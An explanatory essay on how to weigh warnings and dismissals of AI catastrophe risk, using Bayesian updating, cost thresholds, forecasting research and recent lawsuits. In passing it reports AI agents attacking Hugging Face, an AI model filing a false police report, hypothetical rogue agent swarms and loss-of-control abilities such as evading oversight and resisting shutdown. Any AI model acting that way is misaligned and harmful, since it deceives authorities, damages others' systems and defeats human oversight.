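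The security specialists in Sabin's article address the part of the question that AI researchers are least qualified to answer. Rahul Madduluri of Doppel thought persistent swarms could already cause billions of dollars in damage by compromising a few widely used software providers. Numa Dhamani of iVerify called taking over the whole internet nearly impossible because it runs on so many different networks. Rob Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, pointed out that a swarm needs costly computing power, unlike a traditional botnet, which runs on hijacked devices. Greg Notch of Expel called the idea "far-fetched". Security companies tend to benefit from customers' fear, so the doubts of Dhamani and Notch deserve slightly more weight than a similar firm's alarm. But they mostly doubt a takeover of the entire internet, and a major event could be much smaller.

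Suppose that before seeing the report, a reader thought there was a 5% chance that by 9 October 2027 an AI-driven cyberattack would cut at least a million people off from their bank accounts, the internet, power or water for six hours. The reader might think such a report had a 0.8 chance of appearing if the attack was coming and a 0.5 chance if it wasn't, since the Hugging Face incident and Amodei's essay had already alarmed the industry. The likelihood ratio is then 1.6, which raises the estimate to about 8%. Someone more impressed by the insiders' access might use 0.8 and 0.2, which gives 17%. Both are substantial increases, but neither is close to "inevitable". Whether 8% or 17% would justify precautions depends on how much the precautions cost and how much harm they would prevent.

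The report should have much less effect on anyone's estimate of extinction risk. Criminals or rogue agents could black out a region without coming close to ending humanity, and the insiders told Axios nothing new about how a blackout might lead to something worse.

### A procedure for warnings and dismissals

The steps below apply to both "AI will cause a catastrophe" and "AI risk is science fiction". For a dismissal, the evidence is the fact that someone dismissed the risk, which normally has a likelihood ratio below 1.

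1. Write down your own estimate before considering the claim, for an event with a definition and a date. If the claim is too vague to match any such event, leave the estimate alone.
2. Find the original statement and check its wording. Treat everyone who is only repeating it as part of the same source.
3. Check whatever facts and arguments you can, and adjust your estimate for any that are new to you.
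4. For the part you have to take on trust, ask what the speaker can see that you can't, and which part of the question falls within their field.
5. Estimate how likely they would be to say this if the danger were real, and how likely if it were not. Allow for what they gain by saying it and what they lose by being wrong.
6. Multiply your odds by the ratio, once. Repeat with the most generous and the most sceptical numbers you find plausible, and keep the whole range.
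7. Imagine someone with the same access, stake and record making the opposite claim just as confidently. If you would have discounted that person more heavily, go back to step 5.

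## How policymakers can act on claims that cannot be scored

A policymaker who has discounted a warning still has to decide what to do about it. A small chance of a very large loss can justify a modest expense, which is why people buy fire insurance without expecting a fire.

### When a small probability is enough

Suppose a measure costs 1 unit and would remove a tenth of the risk of a catastrophe that would cost 1,000 units. If the probability of the catastrophe is *p*, the measure can be expected to save *p* × 0.1 × 1,000, or 100*p*. It pays for itself when *p* is above 1%. In general,

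threshold = cost / (share of the risk removed × size of the loss).

In the 2022 tournament, the median estimate of extinction from AI by 2100 was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters. The measure saves 3 units for every unit spent at the experts' estimate but only 0.38 at the superforecasters', so the two groups would give opposite advice. Averaging the estimates doesn't help much, because the result depends on the method. A plain average gives 1.7%, well above the 1% needed to break even, while averaging the log-odds gives 1.07%, barely above it.

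For many other measures the two groups would agree. The figures below are invented, with the loss still at 1,000 units.

| Measure | Cost | Share of risk removed | Threshold | At 3% | At 0.38% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting and backup systems | 0.1 | 5% | 0.2% | Worth it | Worth it |
| Licences for the largest AI models | 1 | 10% | 1% | Worth it | Not worth it |
| A long halt to AI development | 50 | 50% | 10% | Not worth it | Not worth it |

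Even a heavily discounted warning can change a decision if an official's estimate is already close to the threshold for acting. An official who puts the risk at 0.8% and hears a warning with a likelihood ratio of only 1.5 should move to about 1.2%, which is enough to justify the licences. A much stronger warning that raised another official's estimate from 2% to 23% would not affect the decision on licences, which 2% already justified, but it would change the decision on a halt.

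The other inputs are guesses too. If licences removed 2% of the risk instead of 10%, the threshold would be 5%. A commentator can be right about the danger and still propose a remedy that isn't worth adopting.

### When the stakes swamp the probability

Some people think extinction would be far worse than the deaths of everyone alive, because it would also prevent all future lives. If that raises the loss from 1,000 units to a billion, the probability threshold for the same measure falls from 1% to one in 100 million, which almost any claim would meet, including a stranger's hunch.

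Philosophers call the extreme version Pascal's mugging. A mugger with no weapon asks for your wallet and promises an astronomical reward tomorrow in return. However unlikely you think he is to pay, he can name a reward large enough to make handing over the wallet look like a good bet. The name comes from Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of an infinite reward makes it rational to believe in God.

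One objection is that this reasoning lets whoever makes the biggest claim control the decision. A partial remedy is to believe claims less as the claimed stakes grow. If a claim with ten times the stakes is also ten times less believable, the person making it gains nothing by exaggerating.

The stakes can be huge on both sides of a decision. Halting AI might prevent extinction, but it might also prevent an invention that would have stopped a deadly pandemic. If each possibility has a probability of around one in 100 million, nobody can tell which is more likely, so policymakers can't use an expected-value calculation to decide.

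Ignoring all tiny probabilities would also be a mistake. The chance of dying on any one car journey is tiny, but wearing a seat belt is still sensible because it takes almost no effort and people make thousands of journeys. Neither 3% nor 0.38% is that small. The objections to Pascal's mugging are good reasons not to decide based only on the size of a possible loss, but they don't justify dismissing a risk of 1%.

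### The argument that the probabilities are too unreliable

The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, object to using these estimates at all. Their starting point is legitimacy. A government that imposes costs on people, for example by restricting the release of open AI models, owes them an explanation that it can defend in public. They argue that nobody can provide one for a probability of extinction:

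1. Past cases don't supply the number. Insurers can price car accidents because they have records of similar drivers, but no earlier event resembles losing control of a superintelligent AI.
2. Theory doesn't supply it either. Scientists can estimate the risk from large asteroids by extrapolating from thousands of small impacts and applying physics. The risk from AI depends on technology and politics, for which no such model exists.
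3. That leaves personal judgement, and judgements differ enormously. In the 2022 tournament, the 75th percentile of the AI experts' extinction estimates was at least 100 times the 25th percentile of the superforecasters'.
4. Track records can't show whose judgement to trust, because extinction is unlike anything forecasters have been scored on, and scores barely register exaggerated estimates of rare events.
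5. Averaging doesn't help if forecasters share a bias. People who think AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people worried about extinction may be more likely to take up forecasting.

They conclude that governments should reject restrictions on AI development and choose policies that would help even if the risk were negligible.

The claim about rare events rests on a thought experiment in which two forecasters know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a forecast below 1%. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that telling them apart with confidence would take about a trillion forecasts using the Brier score, and about a hundred million using a logarithmic score, which penalizes confident errors more heavily.

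Those figures assume that the two forecasters answer different questions, so luck in the questions hides a tiny difference in skill. If both answered the same questions, about 80,000 would be enough to detect the difference with the Brier score, or roughly 800 if every event had a true probability below 1%. Even fewer would reveal gross exaggeration. If someone gives a 1% chance to each of 300 independent events whose real chance is one in a million, almost certainly none will happen. If 1% were right, there would be only about a 5% chance of that. So researchers could measure skill at judging rare events. But Narayanan and Kapoor have a stronger argument on whether that skill would carry over to extinction.

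Their discussion of bias is one-sided. They concede in a footnote that forecasters might also underestimate the risk, but leave this out of their main argument because they think the burden of proof falls on people who want restrictions. Most forecasters have since turned out to have underestimated AI capabilities. They also say that anyone who does use the tournament's numbers should prefer those from forecasting specialists to those from AI experts, but the evidence that such specialists beat domain experts is much weaker than commonly believed.

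Molly Hickman of the forecasting site Metaculus replied in *A case for nuanced risk assessment* (2024) that probabilities make people accountable, because others can track who is consistently accurate about AI progress. She added that probabilities work alongside scenario planning. Narayanan and Kapoor accept forecasts of AI milestones, so the dispute is about whether accuracy on milestones is evidence of accuracy on extinction, and the scores so far suggest that it is very weak evidence.

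The podcast Doom Debates replied more bluntly in *P(Doom) Estimates Shouldn't Inform Policy??* (2024), accusing the essay of misunderstanding the basics of Bayesian reasoning. On a Bayesian view, nobody can avoid having a probability. An official who turns down the 1-unit measure because the numbers are unreliable is acting as if the risk were below 1%, whether or not anyone writes that down. This describes the choice correctly, but it doesn't help the official justify it to the people who pay for it.

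The best reply, from a reader's comment under the essay, is that if the risk is too uncertain to estimate, Narayanan and Kapoor can't be confident that restrictions are "likely to increase x-risk", as they also claim. That claim is an unscored forecast too, and it greatly affects the arithmetic. If the 1-unit measure has a three-in-four chance of removing a tenth of the risk and a one-in-four chance of adding a tenth, the probability of catastrophe needed to justify it doubles to 2%. If the two outcomes are equally likely, no probability would justify it.

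Another commenter asked how forecasters assume people will respond to the risk when they give a probability of doom. A forecaster may give a low estimate because they expect governments to act, so the low estimate is not a reason for governments to do nothing. Sarma and colleagues suggest that decision-makers have made little use of forecasts partly because a probability alone doesn't show what difference a policy would make.

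Narayanan and Kapoor's later work puts more weight on preparing for powerful AI. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, compared AI to electricity and the internet and rejected the picture of it as a separate, superintelligent species. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan announced a research organization built on the view that AI is transformative but that human and organizational change will limit how fast it takes effect. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and want early warning if AI starts to automate AI research. They call resilience, society's ability to withstand and recover from harm, the most neglected defence.

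Much spending on resilience is easier to justify under the threshold calculation because its other benefits offset the cost. If backup power for hospitals costs 1 unit but saves 0.9 units in ordinary blackouts, the net cost is 0.1. If it also removed a tenth of the AI risk, the threshold would be 0.1%, which both medians from the tournament meet. But backup generators can't replace every other measure, particularly against an AI system that people cannot stop.

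### When waiting for a record means waiting for the disaster

Nobody can settle a dispute about extinction risk in the usual way, by waiting for more data, and for lesser catastrophes the decisive data may be the catastrophe itself. The pseudonymous blogger titotal points out in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* that extrapolating from the few deaths AI has caused would probably give a very low chance of extinction. But that estimate would describe current AI, and the worry is about future systems.

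Under the version of the precautionary principle that governments adopted in the 1992 Rio Declaration, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. The cost-effectiveness requirement sets a threshold for action. Without it, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein has argued, the principle can forbid every option, because precautions create risks of their own.

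Waiting is sometimes the better choice. Suppose an official thinks the true risk is equally likely to be 3% or 0.38%, and that a year of research would reveal which. Buying the 1-unit measure now has an expected gain of 0.69 units. Waiting lets the official skip the measure if the risk turns out to be 0.38%. If the danger is spread evenly over the rest of the century, waiting has a higher expected gain, about 0.98 units. If 40% of the danger falls within the coming year, the expected gain from waiting drops to 0.4 units, and the official should act now.

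That example assumes that research would settle the matter, but even the best cruxes found so far would settle very little. If the official would learn almost nothing from a year of research, there is little reason to wait, no matter how distant the danger is.

Sarma and colleagues compare the problem to defence planning. Military planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without waiting for everyone to agree on how likely it is. They pick scenarios that are plausible, consequential and hard to cope with. This is a sound way to choose what to prepare for, though a government can't use it to decide how much to spend.

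### Probability scales and confidence ratings

Intelligence agencies have long had to give policymakers judgements that nobody can check in time. Britain and the United States now use official probability scales like the one Sherman Kent proposed. The British scale is the PHIA yardstick, named after the Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment, who is responsible for analytical standards. The American scale is in Intelligence Community Directive 203 (ICD 203).

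| British term | Range | American term | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote chance | 0–5% | Almost no chance | 1–5% |
| Highly unlikely | 10–20% | Very unlikely | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | 25–35% | Unlikely | 20–45% |
| Realistic possibility | 40–50% | Roughly even chance | 45–55% |
| Likely | 55–75% | Likely | 55–80% |
| Highly likely | 80–90% | Very likely | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | 95–100% | Almost certain | 95–99% |

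The scales help only if readers see the numbers. In an online experiment with 924 people, Wintle and colleagues (2019) found that readers interpreted the terms as ICD 203 defines them about 32% of the time when they saw only the words, and 66% when the range appeared in brackets beside each term. A separate table that readers could click to open made little difference.

Verbal probability scales are too coarse at the low end for AI catastrophe. The experts' 3% and the superforecasters' 0.38% both count as a "remote chance" on Britain's scale, although they fall on opposite sides of the 1% threshold. An adviser should give the number as well as the phrase.

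Officials also need to know how good the evidence is. ICD 203 separates confidence in a judgement from the likelihood of an event, and forbids analysts to put both in the same sentence, since "a high-confidence judgement that an attack is unlikely" is easy to misread. The political scientist Jeffrey Friedman and the economist Richard Zeckhauser divide confidence into three parts: the quality of the evidence, the range of reasonable opinion, and how much new information could change the estimate. The third is the most useful for deciding whether to wait. Narayanan and Kapoor say that forecasts of AI extinction do poorly on the first two.

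Without such guidance, people can interpret the same probability very differently. Narayanan and Kapoor recall that Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, considered herself a techno-optimist because she put the probability of doom at only 15%, which is five times the AI experts' median.

### Elicitation, standing panels and disclosure

In structured expert elicitation, experts follow a fixed procedure instead of having a general discussion. In a version developed by the mathematician Roger Cooke, they give a range for the unknown quantity and for perhaps ten related quantities whose true values the organizers know or soon will. Experts whose ranges for the related quantities are narrow and usually contain the true value get more weight in the final answer.

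Colson and Cooke (2017) examined 33 such studies, using some of the test questions to set the weights and the rest to check them. Weighting by performance beat equal weighting in 26 studies on a measure that combined accuracy with informativeness. The weighted answers were more precise, though slightly less well calibrated. This is decent evidence for weighting by performance on questions such as how fast a pollutant spreads. For AI catastrophe, the organizers would have to find test questions similar enough to the real one, which is the difficulty Narayanan and Kapoor raise. Elicitation is more promising for parts of the problem, such as how many hospitals could run for three days without a network.

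Governments can also keep a permanent panel of forecasters. Britain has run an internal forecasting platform, Cosmic Bazaar, since 2020, and LEAP, which is outside government, does something similar for AI. The Good Judgment Project's results are strong evidence that such panels can improve short-term political forecasts. A panel on AI would need AI specialists as well as superforecasters, and it would need to update its forecasts frequently. Sarma and colleagues warn that annual assessments would be too slow if transformative AI arrives in the late 2020s.

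Taking part in forecasting exercises may be useful in itself. Harford argues that much of the value of forecasting and scenario planning comes from experts and decision-makers thinking through the possibilities together. He also reports research by Tetlock, Mellers and Hal Arkes in which joining a forecasting tournament tended to reduce political polarization. Officials would lose that benefit if they simply asked an AI system for a forecast.

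Legislators often hear from people with a large stake in the outcome. Linford (2026) recounts in *Anthropic's call for binding AI rules marks a threshold* that in October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic told British lawmakers that voluntary pledges were not enough, while Reuters reported that both companies had sought control over what outside evaluators could publish about their models. That report doesn't make the companies' advice wrong, but lawmakers should consider both.

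But disclosing interests can backfire. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) had people estimate the value of coins in a jar with help from advisers who could see it better. Some advisers earned more if the estimates were too high. When they had to disclose this, they exaggerated even more, and the people they advised didn't discount the advice enough to make up for it.

The evidence for disclosing past accuracy is better. In experiments by Sah and colleagues, confident advisers who were wrong lost their advantage once people could see their mistakes for free. The US House of Representatives already requires outside witnesses to disclose relevant federal grants and foreign government payments. It could also ask them to list every dated public prediction they have made about AI in the past five years, with the outcomes. Many lists would be short, which would be useful for members to know. Committee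 staff would need to check the lists, since witnesses would have an incentive to leave out predictions that proved wrong.

### Measures tied to triggers

Policymakers who can't agree on a probability may still be able to agree in advance on what would change their minds. A usable trigger needs a measurable event, someone to measure it and an action that follows. Under the EU's AI Act, for example, developers face extra duties if they train a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁵ calculations. The number of calculations is fairly easy to measure but is only a rough guide to how dangerous a model is.

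Sarma and colleagues suggest that the evidence used to trigger a policy should depend on the kind of policy. Safety rules should respond to what AI can do and whether this changes the balance between, say, hackers and defenders. Help for displaced workers can wait until effects appear in the labour market, because governments can compensate people afterwards, which they can't do after a catastrophe.

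Little direct evidence shows that triggers improve decisions about AI, and a badly chosen one could go off too early or too late. Leading benchmarks often become too easy within two years. Kapoor and colleagues see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks that a computer can check and its performance on open-ended ones. When they had leading AI agents write research papers, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the papers. A trigger based on coding tests might therefore go off well before AI can do research on its own, and one based on finished research might leave too little time to respond.

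### How the International AI Safety Report treats disputed risks

More than 100 independent experts contributed to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, and over 30 countries and international organizations nominated members of its advisory panel. The report is organized around an "evidence dilemma", in which governments that act early may adopt measures that prove useless or harmful, while those that wait may leave people unprotected.

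The *International AI Safety Report 2026* separates risks by the quality of the evidence. It describes the evidence on AI-generated media and cybersecurity vulnerabilities as robust. Where uncertainty remains high, it identifies the gaps that research should fill. On loss of control, it lists abilities an AI system would need, such as evading oversight and resisting shutdown, and says that experts disagree widely about how likely it is, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*. Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources notes that the report makes no specific policy recommendations.

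This is a good model for keeping a loud claim from passing as an established one, but officials still have to work out what expert disagreement means for their decision. "Experts disagree widely" could mean that estimates run from 0.01% to 0.1%, in which case an expensive measure is hard to justify, or from 2% to 20%, in which case the disagreement may not affect the decision.

### Executives' warnings in court

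On 12 November 2026 the consumer group Public Citizen and three other nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. They want the court to bar the companies from developing or deploying more capable systems, and to stop AI systems from independently researching such systems (EconoTimes, *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems*, 2026). They rely on California's unfair competition law and also argue that the companies are creating a public nuisance.

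Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) opens with a list of recent incidents, then quotes the companies' own warnings. The nonprofits that filed it add, "Unfortunately, Defendants are not wrong." The quoted warnings vary widely in strength.

| Source | Statement quoted | Probability? | Date? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman, OpenAI, 2015 | AI will "probably most likely lead to the end of the world" | In words only | No |
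| Dario Amodei, Anthropic, 2025 | About a 25% chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" | Yes | No |
| Elon Musk, SpaceX, 2023 | AI has the potential for "civilization destruction" | No | No |
| Google DeepMind, 2025 | Human-level AI could plausibly arrive by 2030 and could "permanently destroy humanity" | No | For its arrival only |
| Mark Zuckerberg, Meta | Superhuman AI raises "many important concerns" | No | No |

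None of these claims could be scored. Altman's was at least partly a quip, since he went on to say that there would be great companies in the meantime. In their complaint, the nonprofits nevertheless write that the companies assign "terrifying and intolerably high odds" to extreme devastation, including everyone's death. The only figure in the table is Amodei's 25% chance of things going "really, really badly", which could cover many outcomes short of extreme devastation. The nonprofits also write that, according to Amodei, the threat includes a large-scale biological attack, but they cite a news report from 2023, two years before he gave the 25% figure.

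The complaint also cites Anthropic's filing for its stock market listing, in which the company warned that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Companies list risks in such filings partly to protect themselves from shareholder lawsuits, so they would probably include many of the same warnings even if they thought the danger was small.

The statements are better evidence of what the companies knew than of how likely disaster is. American courts generally allow a party's own words as evidence against it, and an executive who publicly gives a 25% chance of disaster can hardly claim that it was unforeseeable. But a judge could accept that Amodei believed the figure without accepting that it is accurate.

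The incidents are easier to verify because investigators can establish what happened. They include the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents and a false report that an AI model submitted to the Philadelphia police. A court could order better containment because of these incidents without deciding whether AI might end the world. The nonprofits want much more than better containment, so they need the larger claim.

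Other plaintiffs have asked for less than a complete freeze. Florida wants a judge to stop OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight, and eight other states want to bar it from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure that they share human values, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). If a freeze cost 100 times as much as outside oversight and removed five times as much risk, the probability of catastrophe would have to be 20 times as high to justify a freeze as to justify oversight.

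Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) reports that, as of 13 November, no court had ruled on the nonprofits' claims and no defendant had filed a response. Acting on the warnings can also lead to lawsuits. In September, a separate lawsuit accused Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX's AI division and Google of illegally agreeing to slow AI development. CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal* says the plaintiffs argue that a slowdown would reduce the value customers get from paid subscriptions, and that they trace much of the alleged coordination to Amodei's essay calling for a slowdown.

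### False alarms and missed warnings

A worthwhile precaution will usually look like a waste of money afterwards. Suppose a government faces 1,000 separate risks, each with a 3% chance of a catastrophe that would cost 1,000 units, and it spends 1 unit on each to cut that chance by a tenth. About 970 of the catastrophes would never have happened anyway, 27 happen despite the measures, and the measures prevent three. The government spends 1,000 units and saves 3,000, but critics can truthfully say that 997 of the 1,000 measures achieved nothing.

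False alarms can do harm, however. In 1976 the United States vaccinated about 45 million people against a swine flu pandemic that never came. The vaccine caused roughly one extra case of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder that can cause paralysis, for every 100,000 people vaccinated, or about 450 cases in total. An unnecessary halt to AI development could do far more harm by delaying medical treatments, and repeated false alarms could make people less willing to respond to a real one. Policymakers should weigh these harms as well as those of the catastrophe.

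Policymakers can limit the damage from a false alarm more easily when a measure can be reversed. If a licensing rule expires after three years unless legislators renew it, they have a date on which to reconsider, and companies can resume whatever the rule prevented if it lapses. Officials who miss a warning of a permanent catastrophe cannot correct their mistake afterwards. This is a good reason to accept more false alarms about irreversible harms, provided that the response does little damage or can be reversed.

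In 1998 the Thai meteorologist Smith Dharmasaroja warned that a tsunami could strike the country's south-western coast and urged officials to install sirens. They didn't, because they worried about frightening tourists. The tsunami of December 2004 killed more than 5,000 people in Thailand. One correct warning doesn't prove that Smith was a good forecaster, but officials could have worked out that sirens were cheap without knowing whether he was.
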